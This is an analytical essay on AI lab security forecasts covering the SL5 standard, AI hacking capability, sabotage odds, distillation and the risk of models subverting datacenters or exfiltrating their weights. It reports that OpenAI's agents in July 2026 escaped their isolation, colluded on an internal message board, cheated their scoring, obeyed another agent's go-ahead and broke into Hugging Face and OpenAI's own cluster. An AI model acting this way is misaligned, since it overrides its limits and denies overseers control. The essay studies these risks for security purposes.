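People working with the labs on SL5 expect it to take longer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is the task force's first draft of detailed requirements. The task force aims to give labs the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so that a lab could switch it on within six months of deciding to. Those six months would come after years of preparation, so the plan is consistent with some poll respondents' doubts that six months would be enough. To have SL5 working in December 2027, a lab would need the option by June 2027.

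The draft covers only the measures that take longest to arrange, such as secure buildings, special hardware and staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues write that labs can't add these at short notice. About 100 people took part in the technical work, including security engineers from frontier labs. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head, with a note that this doesn't imply endorsement. The task force exists to get labs to prepare for SL5, so it has a motive to urge them to start now. Its members also know the labs' practical limits far better than an outside forecaster could. Their dates are goals, which projects of this size tend to miss.

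Four of the controls show why the work takes so long and what it would cost in research speed.

**Isolating the weights.** The standard puts a lab's sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, machines that hold the strongest models sit in "weight enclaves", each with a hardware-enforced upload limit. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. To move more data than the limit allows, staff carry it on encrypted drives.

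This limit would rule out the way OpenBrain works in early 2027, when two datacenters train Agent-2 together over fast connections. Thiergart and colleagues warn that training across several sites might not be feasible under their rules. The only alternative they mention, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning in which the sites synchronise once a day by exchanging drives. Copying a finished model to other sites would be easier, since a few drives can hold it. The limit also restricts what a model can send to researchers elsewhere in the lab. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or having it send out plans for experiments, with weaker models doing much of the work.

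**Approving all code in advance.** Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed may run inside an enclave. The standard bans interactive coding there, so researchers couldn't try something on the model, look at the result and try again. This would most slow work that needs the weights, such as fine-tuning and research on how a model works inside, because researchers would have to wait for tests and a signature each time they had a new idea. AI systems could still write and run experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves without full human review, so automated research could stay fast until an experiment needed the best model's weights.

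The standard has five clearance levels. People with the highest may enter the secure areas without an escort, and the lab rechecks them every 13 months. Everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, needs an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and at least two must approve any operation on the weights. The rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them, and staff can't bring in phones or make video calls there.

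In her 2025 talk, Thiergart explained why ordinary government methods wouldn't work for AI labs. Clearances take too long, a very high share of technical staff aren't American citizens, and separating information as strictly as governments do would reduce productivity too much. She also doubted that the best engineers would move to a datacenter in the desert. The standard instead lets a lab connect remote offices, for example in San Francisco, if they meet the same building rules, so each office needs construction work to add shielded walls, alarms and double-door entrances. The standard lists as one of its main open questions whether private vetting can be good enough at all, because a company can't search the records that a government can.

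**Chips that protect weights from the host computer.** AI chips plug into a host computer, which feeds them data. The standard requires chips that keep a model safe even when an attacker controls the host, by decrypting the weights only inside the chip and blocking the host's access to the chip's memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on a protected area in the host's main processor to do this, and chipmakers don't generally promise to withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to leak data that no single one would reveal.

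The long lead time for this control is a bigger problem than any slowdown in research. Chipmakers have to include the features before they finalise a chip's design, so labs need to request them years ahead. Most of the chips in use at the end of 2027 will use designs that are already finished or nearly so. A lab that wanted SL5 by then would have to make up for missing features with stronger physical barriers and fewer people with access. The thieves in *AI 2027* exploit a similar weakness when they defeat OpenBrain's encryption through its hardware.

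The standard also requires shielded cabinets for the machines that hold the strongest models, because a spy with the right equipment could learn something from the machines' radio emissions. The authors think a sufficiently advanced model might even use the emissions to send messages. The cabinets cut them by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power.

### Anthropic's trial of an isolated network

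Only Anthropic has reported publicly on trying some of this. One of its planned "moonshot" security projects was a mock-up of a research environment under extreme security. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on ordinary improvements. It added that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". That period includes December 2027.

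In October Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved this phase. Staff had built prototype isolated environments and run real workloads in them to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity. They had looked at which systems would take longest to change, listed the controls they needed and begun using some of them. They hadn't focused on the corresponding physical security. Anthropic also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

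Anthropic hasn't published how much productivity is lost, which would be useful to others. Its doubts predate the prototype, and it may have become more optimistic since, though it didn't say so in its October update. It was also judging what it could do with its own resources, while Dean assumes that the government steps in. More money and authority would help with vetting, construction and suppliers, but would do less to reduce the slowdown in research, which is the main reason a lab in a race would resist isolating its network.

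There are two good arguments for Dean's earlier date. First, WSL5 is narrower than SL5, because it concerns only the theft of weights within two months. Thiergart and colleagues also require protection against sabotage and the theft of research secrets, and they accept that a lab worried only about weights and encryption keys could follow fewer of the building rules. A single isolated building with a strict data limit might come close to WSL5 while falling well short of SL5. Second, the scenario's AI systems are far better than today's by late 2027, and could rewrite insecure software and watch for intruders faster than any human team could. They would help much less with the slow parts of the task force's list, which are pouring concrete, replacing chips and persuading researchers to give up their phones.

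### What the American government has done

Nevo argued in 2025 that the US government should start developing the tools for SL5 before it needed them. Companies bear only part of the damage when someone steals or sabotages their models, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. If national security depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states tomorrow, he wrote, the United States would be years from being able to do so. He proposed a two-to-three-year sprint, led by the White House, to develop the tools without requiring anyone to use them immediately.

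The government would first study whether it could convert existing sites, then pay for small pilot datacenters that could run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, the pilots could also house a model that turned out after training to need protection. The government would then build full-size secure datacenters, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. It would own them and run them with companies, much as it does its national laboratories. These three stages would be hard to fit into 12 months, even if they overlapped.

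The public steps since then are much smaller. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, released a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which analyses threats and security gaps and gives basic recommendations. According to a law firm's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft carries out the Trump administration's plan for new technical standards for high-security AI datacenters. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a research paper from five months earlier, had already argued that these datacenters are a distinct kind of facility and face threats from capable states and sophisticated insiders. The NIST draft is useful groundwork for standards, but it provides no buildings, vetted staff or money.

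In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese AI firms of using large-scale distillation to copy American models' abilities, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The accusation shows that the agencies are watching Chinese companies closely. But distillation trains one model on another's answers and doesn't require access to its weights, so a warning about it doesn't make the weights any safer.

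Gekker and colleagues suggest that much of the necessary cooperation has yet to be built. They call for the government to share classified warnings with labs, help vet staff for sensitive work and pay for protections that no company could justify commercially. Their experts' top priority was a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Deterrence makes sense if the labs can't keep a determined state out. In the scenario, though, the United States would have to deter a Chinese leadership that already fears losing the race, and its cyberattacks after the theft do no serious immediate damage.

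Dean's forecast doesn't depend on the government having acted by now, because he expects it to step in after the theft. But the less it has prepared, the more of the work has to be done in those 12 months. The published estimates give a later date than his.

| Source | Estimate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | WSL5 in December 2027, after about 12 months of work | Top-priority government effort and very capable AI |
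| Dean's poll, January 2025 | 41.5% chance that a Stargate-size cluster meets SL5 before 2028 | None stated |
| Nevo, 2025 | Two to three years to create the option of SL5 | National programme across several agencies |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to switch it on | Labs and suppliers start the slow work now |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Doubtful that isolated networks are feasible within one to two years | One company's own planning |

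Events are moving more slowly than in the scenario, which also makes Dean's date later. He published his forecast 32 months before December 2027. At 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed, those 32 months of progress would take 36 to 46, which puts WSL5 between spring 2028 and early 2029. This matches the task force's target partly by luck, because Dean's date depends on how fast AI improves and the task force's on how long it takes to construct buildings and make chips.

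The 41.5 per cent chance that respondents gave in January 2025 now looks much too high, because only one of the almost three years they were forecasting is left. For a lab's whole research operation, a one in ten chance of WSL5 by the end of 2027 seems generous. The odds are better for a single isolated site that only runs a finished model, like Nevo's pilots. That wouldn't be enough for OpenBrain, which would also have to protect the datacenters where it keeps training Agent-2.

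If strong security comes a year later than in the scenario and new models keep arriving at the same rate, China could try to steal several more of them, each more useful to its own research than the last.

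## Do AI hackers favour the thief or the defender?

If AI can do a hacker's work for less, attackers at every RAND grade become stronger, and a lab's security level falls even if the lab changes nothing. But the lab can also use the same AI to find flaws in its own systems and then repair them. Dean therefore forecast how good each side's AI hackers would be and how much they could damage the other side's research. Real models have become good hackers sooner than he expected. In the short run, AI hacking probably helps the thief more, because finding a flaw takes less time than repairing it everywhere and repairs don't stop someone who has a valid password.

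### How the forecast measures hacking

Dean starts from Cybench, whose 40 problems come from four professional hacking competitions. In each problem, the hacker has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The fastest human teams took between two minutes and 25 hours per problem. Dean allows the AI ten attempts at each, tells it after every attempt whether it was right, and requires it to cost no more than the humans' wages.

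Cybench can't measure further progress once a model solves all 40 problems, so Dean adds a measure with no ceiling, the hacking horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of work by a top five-person team, at which a model succeeds half the time. He uses some guesses to convert Cybench results into horizons. Competition problems are more clearly specified than real hacking jobs, so he treats solving all the Cybench problems of a given length as equivalent to solving half of all hacking tasks of that length. Competition problems are also chosen to be solvable, while a team on a real job might have to try about five approaches before one worked, so he divides the length by five. A model that solves everything on Cybench, up to the 25-hour problem, gets a horizon of 5 hours.

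His third measure, top-hacker equivalents, converts the horizon into a number of people. In August 2027 OpenBrain's best model has a horizon of 400 hours. Five people working for 400 hours put in 2,000 hours of work, which is a single 8-hour day for 250 people. Spread over 200 hours each, it is the work of 10 people. (Dean calls 200 hours a work week in one place and a month in another. A month is about right.)

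The figure of 250 is too high, because 250 people who work on a target for one day can't build on what they learn as five people can over ten weeks. Dean assumes that the efficiency large teams gain from specialising cancels out what they lose. His definition also requires the AI to match the team on 95 per cent of tasks, but he doesn't adjust for the fact that an AI with a 400-hour horizon fails half of them.

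Some of DeepCent's figures don't follow from its horizons either. A 10-hour horizon in April 2027 gives about 6 hackers for a day, but the table lists 15, the same as for OpenBrain. In December, a 4,000-hour horizon gives 2,500 hackers, but the table lists 5,000.

### The forecast against results up to December 2026

Dean expected OpenBrain's best internal model to score 80 per cent on Cybench in December 2025 and 100 per cent in December 2026. Models reached both scores early. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89 per cent in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 scored 100 per cent in February 2026, according to notes by hugobowne on the technical report for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. These scores are averages over single attempts, a harder test than Dean's ten attempts with feedback. AI World says Opus 4.6 reached 100 per cent only when it had up to 30 tries, but it seems to have misread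 the 30 trials per problem that Anthropic averaged. Either way, Anthropic stopped treating Cybench as a useful measure ten months before Dean expected any model to solve all of it.

Horizons are harder to compare, because most studies time individual experts, while Dean uses a team of five. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found that the best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time at 6-minute tasks. A smooth curve through Dean's figures gives 22 minutes for that date. Dean's estimate for December 2024 was already 10 minutes, so his starting point seems too high.

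Real models then caught up. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional hackers to estimate how long a large set of tasks would take a human. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 452* that the best models of early 2026, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, succeeded half the time at tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours. Five experts sharing such a task would need between 38 minutes, if they could divide it perfectly, and 3.2 hours, if they couldn't divide it at all. Dean's curve gives about 1 hour 10 minutes for February 2026, within that range. But the Lyptus results count against his way of converting Cybench scores. By his rule, a perfect score should have given Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours, while the Lyptus results allow at most 3.2.

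The next jump put real models ahead. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on self-contained hacking tasks, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours. To compare models fairly, it limits how much text each may produce. By February 2026 it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two models released in April beat this trend by a wide margin, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth after AISI removed the text limit.

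Dean's curve gives a horizon of about an hour and a half for April 2026. A team of five would need at least 1.6 hours to do eight hours of expert work, and these models succeeded almost always rather than half the time, so they were probably at or near the 5-hour horizon he expected in December. However, six tasks are a small sample, and AISI had human timings for only a few of them.

AISI also builds simulated company networks (cyber ranges). Its hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design and build. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy has none and follows many of the practices that security agencies recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s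 hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for this test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result can't be converted into a time horizon, but it makes a horizon still below 5 hours hard to believe for the best models.

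| Date | Forecast for OpenBrain's best model | Measured in real models |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Horizon of about 22 minutes | Half of 6-minute tasks (Peters) |
| Late 2025 | Cybench 80%, horizon of 50 minutes | Cybench 89%, on single attempts |
| February 2026 | Horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes | Cybench 100%; half of the tasks that take one expert 3.2 hours |
| April 2026 | Horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes | Nearly all tasks that take one expert 8 to 12 hours |
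| December 2026 | Cybench 100%, horizon of 5 hours | AISI's hardest network, in every completed run |

So the forecast's dates for 2026 were too late, by ten months on Cybench and probably by several months on the horizon, although Dean's scenario as a whole has run ahead of events. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace. It called AI's help to human hackers very strong but its ability to hack alone unclear. The April models and Zero Energy have since largely settled whether AI can hack alone.

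Until the end of 2026, the horizon in Dean's forecast doubles about every five months, close to what AISI measured and to the 5.7 months that Lyptus found, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. After that, it doubles in under two months, then in one month, then every two weeks, until it reaches 200,000 hours in December 2027, about a century of work for a team of five. Dean gets the 2027 figures by assuming that hacking skill rises along with the speed-up in AI research. If OpenBrain's real counterparts don't automate their research in 2027, the 2026 results give no reason to expect hacking skill to grow that fast.

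### Who gains when both sides have the tools

A thief now pays much less for skilled work. RAND's lowest grade of attacker, the hobbyist, has up to $1,000 to spend, which at the median price would buy five attacks like those on Zero Energy. The public model's safeguards should prevent this, but users can remove any safeguards from a model with published weights. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. If that gap holds, anyone could have GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities between about March and June 2027. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also observed one model saving time and money by building on the progress a different model had made against a target, so a lab that doesn't fully clean up after one intruder may make the next attack easier.

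Dean's security levels don't allow for this. If a criminal group can buy far more skilled work with a million dollars than it could when he defined WSL3, a lab that met that level then may no longer meet it.

There is also a good case that AI favours defenders. An AI that finds a flaw in a program can report it to the program's maintainers. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre points out in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that this ability is as useful to software developers as to attackers, and that Mythos Preview has already found thousands of serious flaws. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Anthropic gave the strongest version of the model to the participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. This lets them repair some flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Defenders can also use AI to spot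 intruders and respond to them automatically. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI recommend both uses in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

Nobody has measured which side gains more. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff used AI to do reconstruction work in hours that would otherwise have taken days. But *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that there is no comparable timing for human investigators and no common measure of speed for the two sides, so the episode doesn't establish an advantage for either. The tests that show AI's skill as an attacker mostly leave out the defender, and RAND wants future tests to include people or systems that fight back.

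Timing is a better argument for the thief. Once an AI finds a flaw, the software's maker has to write a repair, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. An attacker can use the flaw until every important target has done so. Britain's agency told organisations in May 2026 to expect a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates, according to the OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026). Over several years, as the stock of old flaws shrinks, the advantage should move to the defender. Dean similarly thinks that during 2028 both countries will be approaching a limit that favours defence.

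OpenBrain starts with more advantages than most defenders. It has a better model than the thieves, the source code of its own systems, and enough chips to search that code for flaws continuously. But it depends on its suppliers to fix hardware flaws like the one the thieves use.

AI also helps less against the insiders the thieves need. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that if both sides can use comparable tools to find flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, physical operations and insider threats. The theft of Agent-2 fits this argument well, because better AI hackers on OpenBrain's side might have closed many of the technical routes in, but an administrator's credentials would still have worked. More secure software makes China's spies more valuable, so the few compromised employees in Dean's forecast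 may matter more than his hacking figures.

### Why America's sabotage works better than China's

Dean also forecast how much each side's hacking would slow the other's AI research, measured as a reduction in the progress multiplier.

| Date | US slows DeepCent by | China slows OpenBrain by | OpenBrain's hacking horizon as a multiple of DeepCent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2% | 1% | 2.5 |
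| April 2027 | 3% | 2% | 2.4 |
| August 2027 | 10% | 3% | 4 |
| December 2027 | 40% | 5% | 50 |

He expects only minor sabotage in 2026, mostly corrupting the other side's training data. After the theft both sides try harder. At first they stay covert, because a hidden bug can delay a project for weeks or months, but later they care less about being caught. Defences also improve, since each side's AIs are patching its own systems. China's isolated Development Zone keeps the damage small until OpenBrain's AIs are far enough ahead to get through. America's scattered datacenters are harder to secure, but China's AIs aren't good enough to take much advantage.

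The 40 per cent comes from Dean's January 2025 poll. He asked how large an advantage in hacking horizon the United States would need in order to gain an extra month's lead within three months by sabotage, which is a slowdown of about a third. The average answer was 23-fold. Dean took this to mean somewhere between 10-fold and 50-fold, and his figures for December 2027 give OpenBrain a 50-fold advantage.

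Advantages of that size come from the extreme pace of AI progress in the last few months of 2027. In the forecast, DeepCent's hackers are about six months behind OpenBrain's in December 2026, consistent with the four to seven months that AISI measured for open-weight models. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a six-month lead makes the leader's horizon about 2.4 times longer, and a fifty-fold advantage requires a lead of more than two years. When the horizon doubles every two weeks, a lead of two and a half months is enough. If AI progress stays near its 2026 pace, the right estimate for late 2027 is closer to Dean's 2 or 3 per cent than to 40.

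Even at 40 per cent, sabotage doesn't decide the race. DeepCent's multiplier in December 2027 is 200, and without the sabotage it would be about 330, still a third of OpenBrain's 1,000. (A footnote illustrates the method by saying that China holds OpenBrain's August multiplier to 25 when it would have been 27.78. That is a cut of 10 per cent, which is the American figure. With China's 3 per cent, it would have been about 25.8.)

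### Guarding the weights against the model itself

An AI running in a datacenter could also steal its own weights. To escape, it would have to copy them out of the building, past the same upload limits, encryption and monitoring that a spy would face. Protecting the weights from China therefore also gives a lab some protection from its own model.

Dean separates three things a hostile model might manage. In partial subversion, it gains control of enough computers to run work that nobody monitors, while staff either don't know or can't take back control without shutting the machines down. In full subversion, it controls a whole cluster, including the means of switching it off, so people would have to alter the hardware to stop it. In self-exfiltration, it copies itself to storage outside the place where its overseers meant to keep it. His odds of success assume that the model tries.

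| Date | OpenBrain: partial subversion | OpenBrain: full subversion | OpenBrain: self-exfiltration | DeepCent: self-exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| April 2027 | 5% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| August 2027 | 30% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| December 2027 | 80% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

These odds are also based on the January poll. Respondents considered an AI doing research in an SL4 datacenter and estimated the horizon at which it could take control of its own server, which averaged 271 days, or escape, which averaged 303. Dean rounds both to a year of work, about 3,000 hours. OpenBrain's best model reaches that horizon around October 2027 and DeepCent's around December.

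On that basis DeepCent's model would have about a 50 per cent chance of escaping at the end of 2027. Dean lowers this to 10 per cent because DeepCent is at WSL5 by then and the respondents were picturing SL4. Even a model that has taken over its server would still have to get several terabytes out of an isolated building with a strict data limit. He leaves 10 per cent because the model has advantages that a foreign spy lacks. It can look for mistakes in the security from inside, and it may be writing the security software, where a model far better than people at hacking could hide a way out. By late 2027 AI may have written most of the security code in use. In the scenario, Agent-4 is in charge of much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity.

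Dean gives OpenBrain's last model of 2027 a 30 per cent chance of escaping from a site that is also at WSL5. WSL5 should stop at least 95 per cent of attempts by the strongest states, so Dean treats the model as at least six times as likely to get the weights out as a top-priority state operation. A lab's security level against people is a poor guide to how it would do against a model of that skill.

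The upload limit also does nothing to prevent subversion. A model can take over machines inside the datacenter without sending out its weights, which helps to explain why partial subversion is at 80 per cent when escape is at 30. Guarding the weights keeps a misaligned model in the datacenter, but the lab needs other controls to stop it from using the computers there.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

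Dean put the chance of partial subversion in 2026 at 1 per cent or less. In July, OpenAI's agents came close to it. OpenAI was testing several models, with reduced safeguards, on ExploitGym, a hard set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but some got around both restrictions and left messages for each other in an internal software store (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). They then broke into Hugging Face. From 13 to 19 July they also attacked OpenAI's own networks, eventually gaining full administrator access to a research cluster.

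Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Most had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, and they wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that the cheating would pass. They weren't trying to escape. OpenAI later found that its version of the scorer didn't make the check they were worried about. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention theft of model weights, though the company afterwards quarantined the weights of the main model involved and tightened access to weights generally.

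Three investigators working for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI but concentrated on the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of the break-in to OpenAI's own cluster comes mainly from OpenAI. The company had little reason to invent something so embarrassing.

The agents had begun with very little access, so the episode is the best evidence so far of how an AI insider could behave. A human spy at OpenBrain is valuable because of the access the company gave them, whereas these agents gained administrator rights by finding previously unknown flaws. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) counted at least three such flaws across the two companies and argued that benchmark results had already suggested models could do this. OpenAI hadn't found the flaws before the agents did, even though it had some of the world's best AI hackers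 in-house.

Some agents also took orders too easily. One hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A foreign service that managed to post on such a board might be able to steer agents inside a lab without recruiting an employee, though nobody has reported this happening.

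Much of this was avoidable. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but hadn't switched them on for these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. When it reran the test with the instructions and controls used in its customers' version, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The case for a high risk from AI insiders in 2026 therefore depends on labs leaving out protections they already have, as OpenAI did. AISI's testers also left out protections, though in a different way. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several such incidents across the sector.

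OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked. A team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know what that meant. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert came early, this could interrupt a two-hour theft like Agent-2's, but not one in which all the servers sent their data at full speed.

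## Would China need to steal the weights?

By the time Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2, DeepCent already has a good model of its own and cheaper ways of learning from American ones. The theft is therefore valuable only for the advantage it adds to these, and only while that advantage lasts.

### What DeepCent gains

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027 and two months behind by August. At that point, AIs make algorithmic research 10 times faster at DeepCent and 25 times faster at OpenBrain. DeepCent has 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and OpenBrain has 20 per cent. *AI 2027* says DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks chips, though its research multiplier is only 40 per cent of OpenBrain's.

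Without the theft, DeepCent, which is six months behind, would have matched January's Agent-2 in July. The trailing American companies release models close to that level the same month, and DeepCent could have learned from those too. So the February theft gives DeepCent Agent-2's abilities roughly five months early. In that time Agent-2 could triple the pace of DeepCent's research, while DeepCent's own best model would have made it 1.5 to 2 times faster. If DeepCent has the chips to get the full benefit, it would make about 15 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in those five months instead of 7 to 10.

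The advantage shrinks quickly. OpenBrain has Agent-3 in March, a month after the theft and about when DeepCent gets Agent-2 running well on its mixed chips. Agent-3 makes OpenBrain's research four times faster at first and ten times faster by June, while an unchanged copy of Agent-2 would still only triple the speed of DeepCent's research. DeepCent reaches a tenfold speedup by August because it keeps training the stolen model, and perhaps because its last spy at OpenBrain passes on the design of Agent-3. The scenario doesn't separate their effects, so the stolen weights may have narrowed the gap less than the story suggests.

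A stolen model loses its value once the thief could have built or bought one as good. The most time a theft can save is therefore how long the thief would otherwise have needed to get an equally good model, minus the time it takes to get the stolen copy working.

The two-month gap that remains in August 2027 also represents more research than DeepCent had to make up before the theft. In 2026, when AI makes OpenBrain's research 1.5 to 2 times faster, a six-month lead represents 9 to 12 months of ordinary research. Between June and August 2027 the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so a two-month lead represents 20 to 50 months.

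### The chips to use a stolen model

Running the stolen model takes less computing power than running experiments. In June 2027, OpenBrain's 250,000 copies of Agent-3 use 6 per cent of its computing power, while their experiments use 25 per cent. In March, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, makes OpenBrain's research only four times as fast, partly because of other bottlenecks. DeepCent could run plenty of copies of Agent-2 on its own chips, but many would have to wait for computing power to test their ideas.

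*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to the scenario, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, converting every AI chip into a number of Nvidia's H100 chips. Dean expected the world to have 40 million by the end of 2026 and China to have about 12 per cent of them, or 4.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total in two separate ways, by adding up the chips it could have obtained and by working back from what its models need. Both estimates came to about 2.8 million. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million in 2025, after quadrupling its computing power two years running, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

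Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, finds his figure for China's share plausible because China owns about 11.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power measured by electricity use. But Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. In H100-equivalents, the unit Dean used, Europe 2031 puts China's share at only about 5 per cent. The 5 per cent figure probably understates what Chinese companies can use, since they also rent chips abroad.

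Jordan Schneider, who founded the ChinaTalk newsletter, said in a July 2026 interview that the rest of the world had 10 to 13 times as much computing power as China (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*). His estimate, which includes access to cloud computing, gives China 7 to 9 per cent of the world total. He expects the ratio to hold for the next five years, because analysts can count the factories and machines that will make the chips.

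China probably has fewer chips than the scenario gives it, so a real DeepCent would get less out of a stolen model. Theft would still be useful, and the shortage may even make a model that speeds up research more attractive, since better methods are one way to make up for missing chips.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival that wants to distil a stronger model goes through roughly these steps:

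1. The rival trains a model of its own on ordinary text, which takes most of the data and a lot of chips.
2. It writes questions and tasks that call for the abilities its model lacks, such as repairing a large program.
3. It sends them to the stronger model, often through many accounts, and saves the answers, with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
4. It throws out the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest, adjusting the weights so that the model becomes more likely to answer in the same way.
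5. It tests the result and goes back with more questions where its model is still weak.

The copy has its own weights and faults. It resembles the stronger model most closely on the kinds of task the rival asked that model to do.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that these companies had taken billions of tokens, in millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Moonshot, for example, they said, had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

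According to the agencies, the companies got around regional bans through "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers that hide where a request comes from. The companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, switched automatically to another route when one was blocked, and checked the answers for signs of tampering by the American company. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

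The agencies added that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can know that its companies are breaking foreign companies' terms of use without having ordered it, whereas in the scenario the leadership itself orders the theft.

Beijing rejected the accusations the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry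 threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies.

The ministry is right about distillation, which the agencies themselves call legitimate and useful. In the scenario, OpenBrain improves Agent-3 by training it to reach in one step the conclusions it would otherwise reach after long thought. Sebastian Mallaby, interviewing Schneider for the Council on Foreign Relations, said "everybody distills everybody" and gave the example of an American company using a Chinese model. Schneider replied that his brother can take $20 out of his wallet but a stranger on the subway can't. The ministry's argument leaves out the resellers and the evaded bans, which are the stronger part of the American complaint.

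It is harder to accept the agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI development and not just a supplement. Ten billion tokens would be about a thousandth of the text used to train one small Chinese open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights. Answers from a strong model are far more useful per token than ordinary web text, because they contain worked solutions that would be expensive to produce any other way. They can save a company months of work late in training. But the company still needs a good model to start from, and the chips and engineers to build it.

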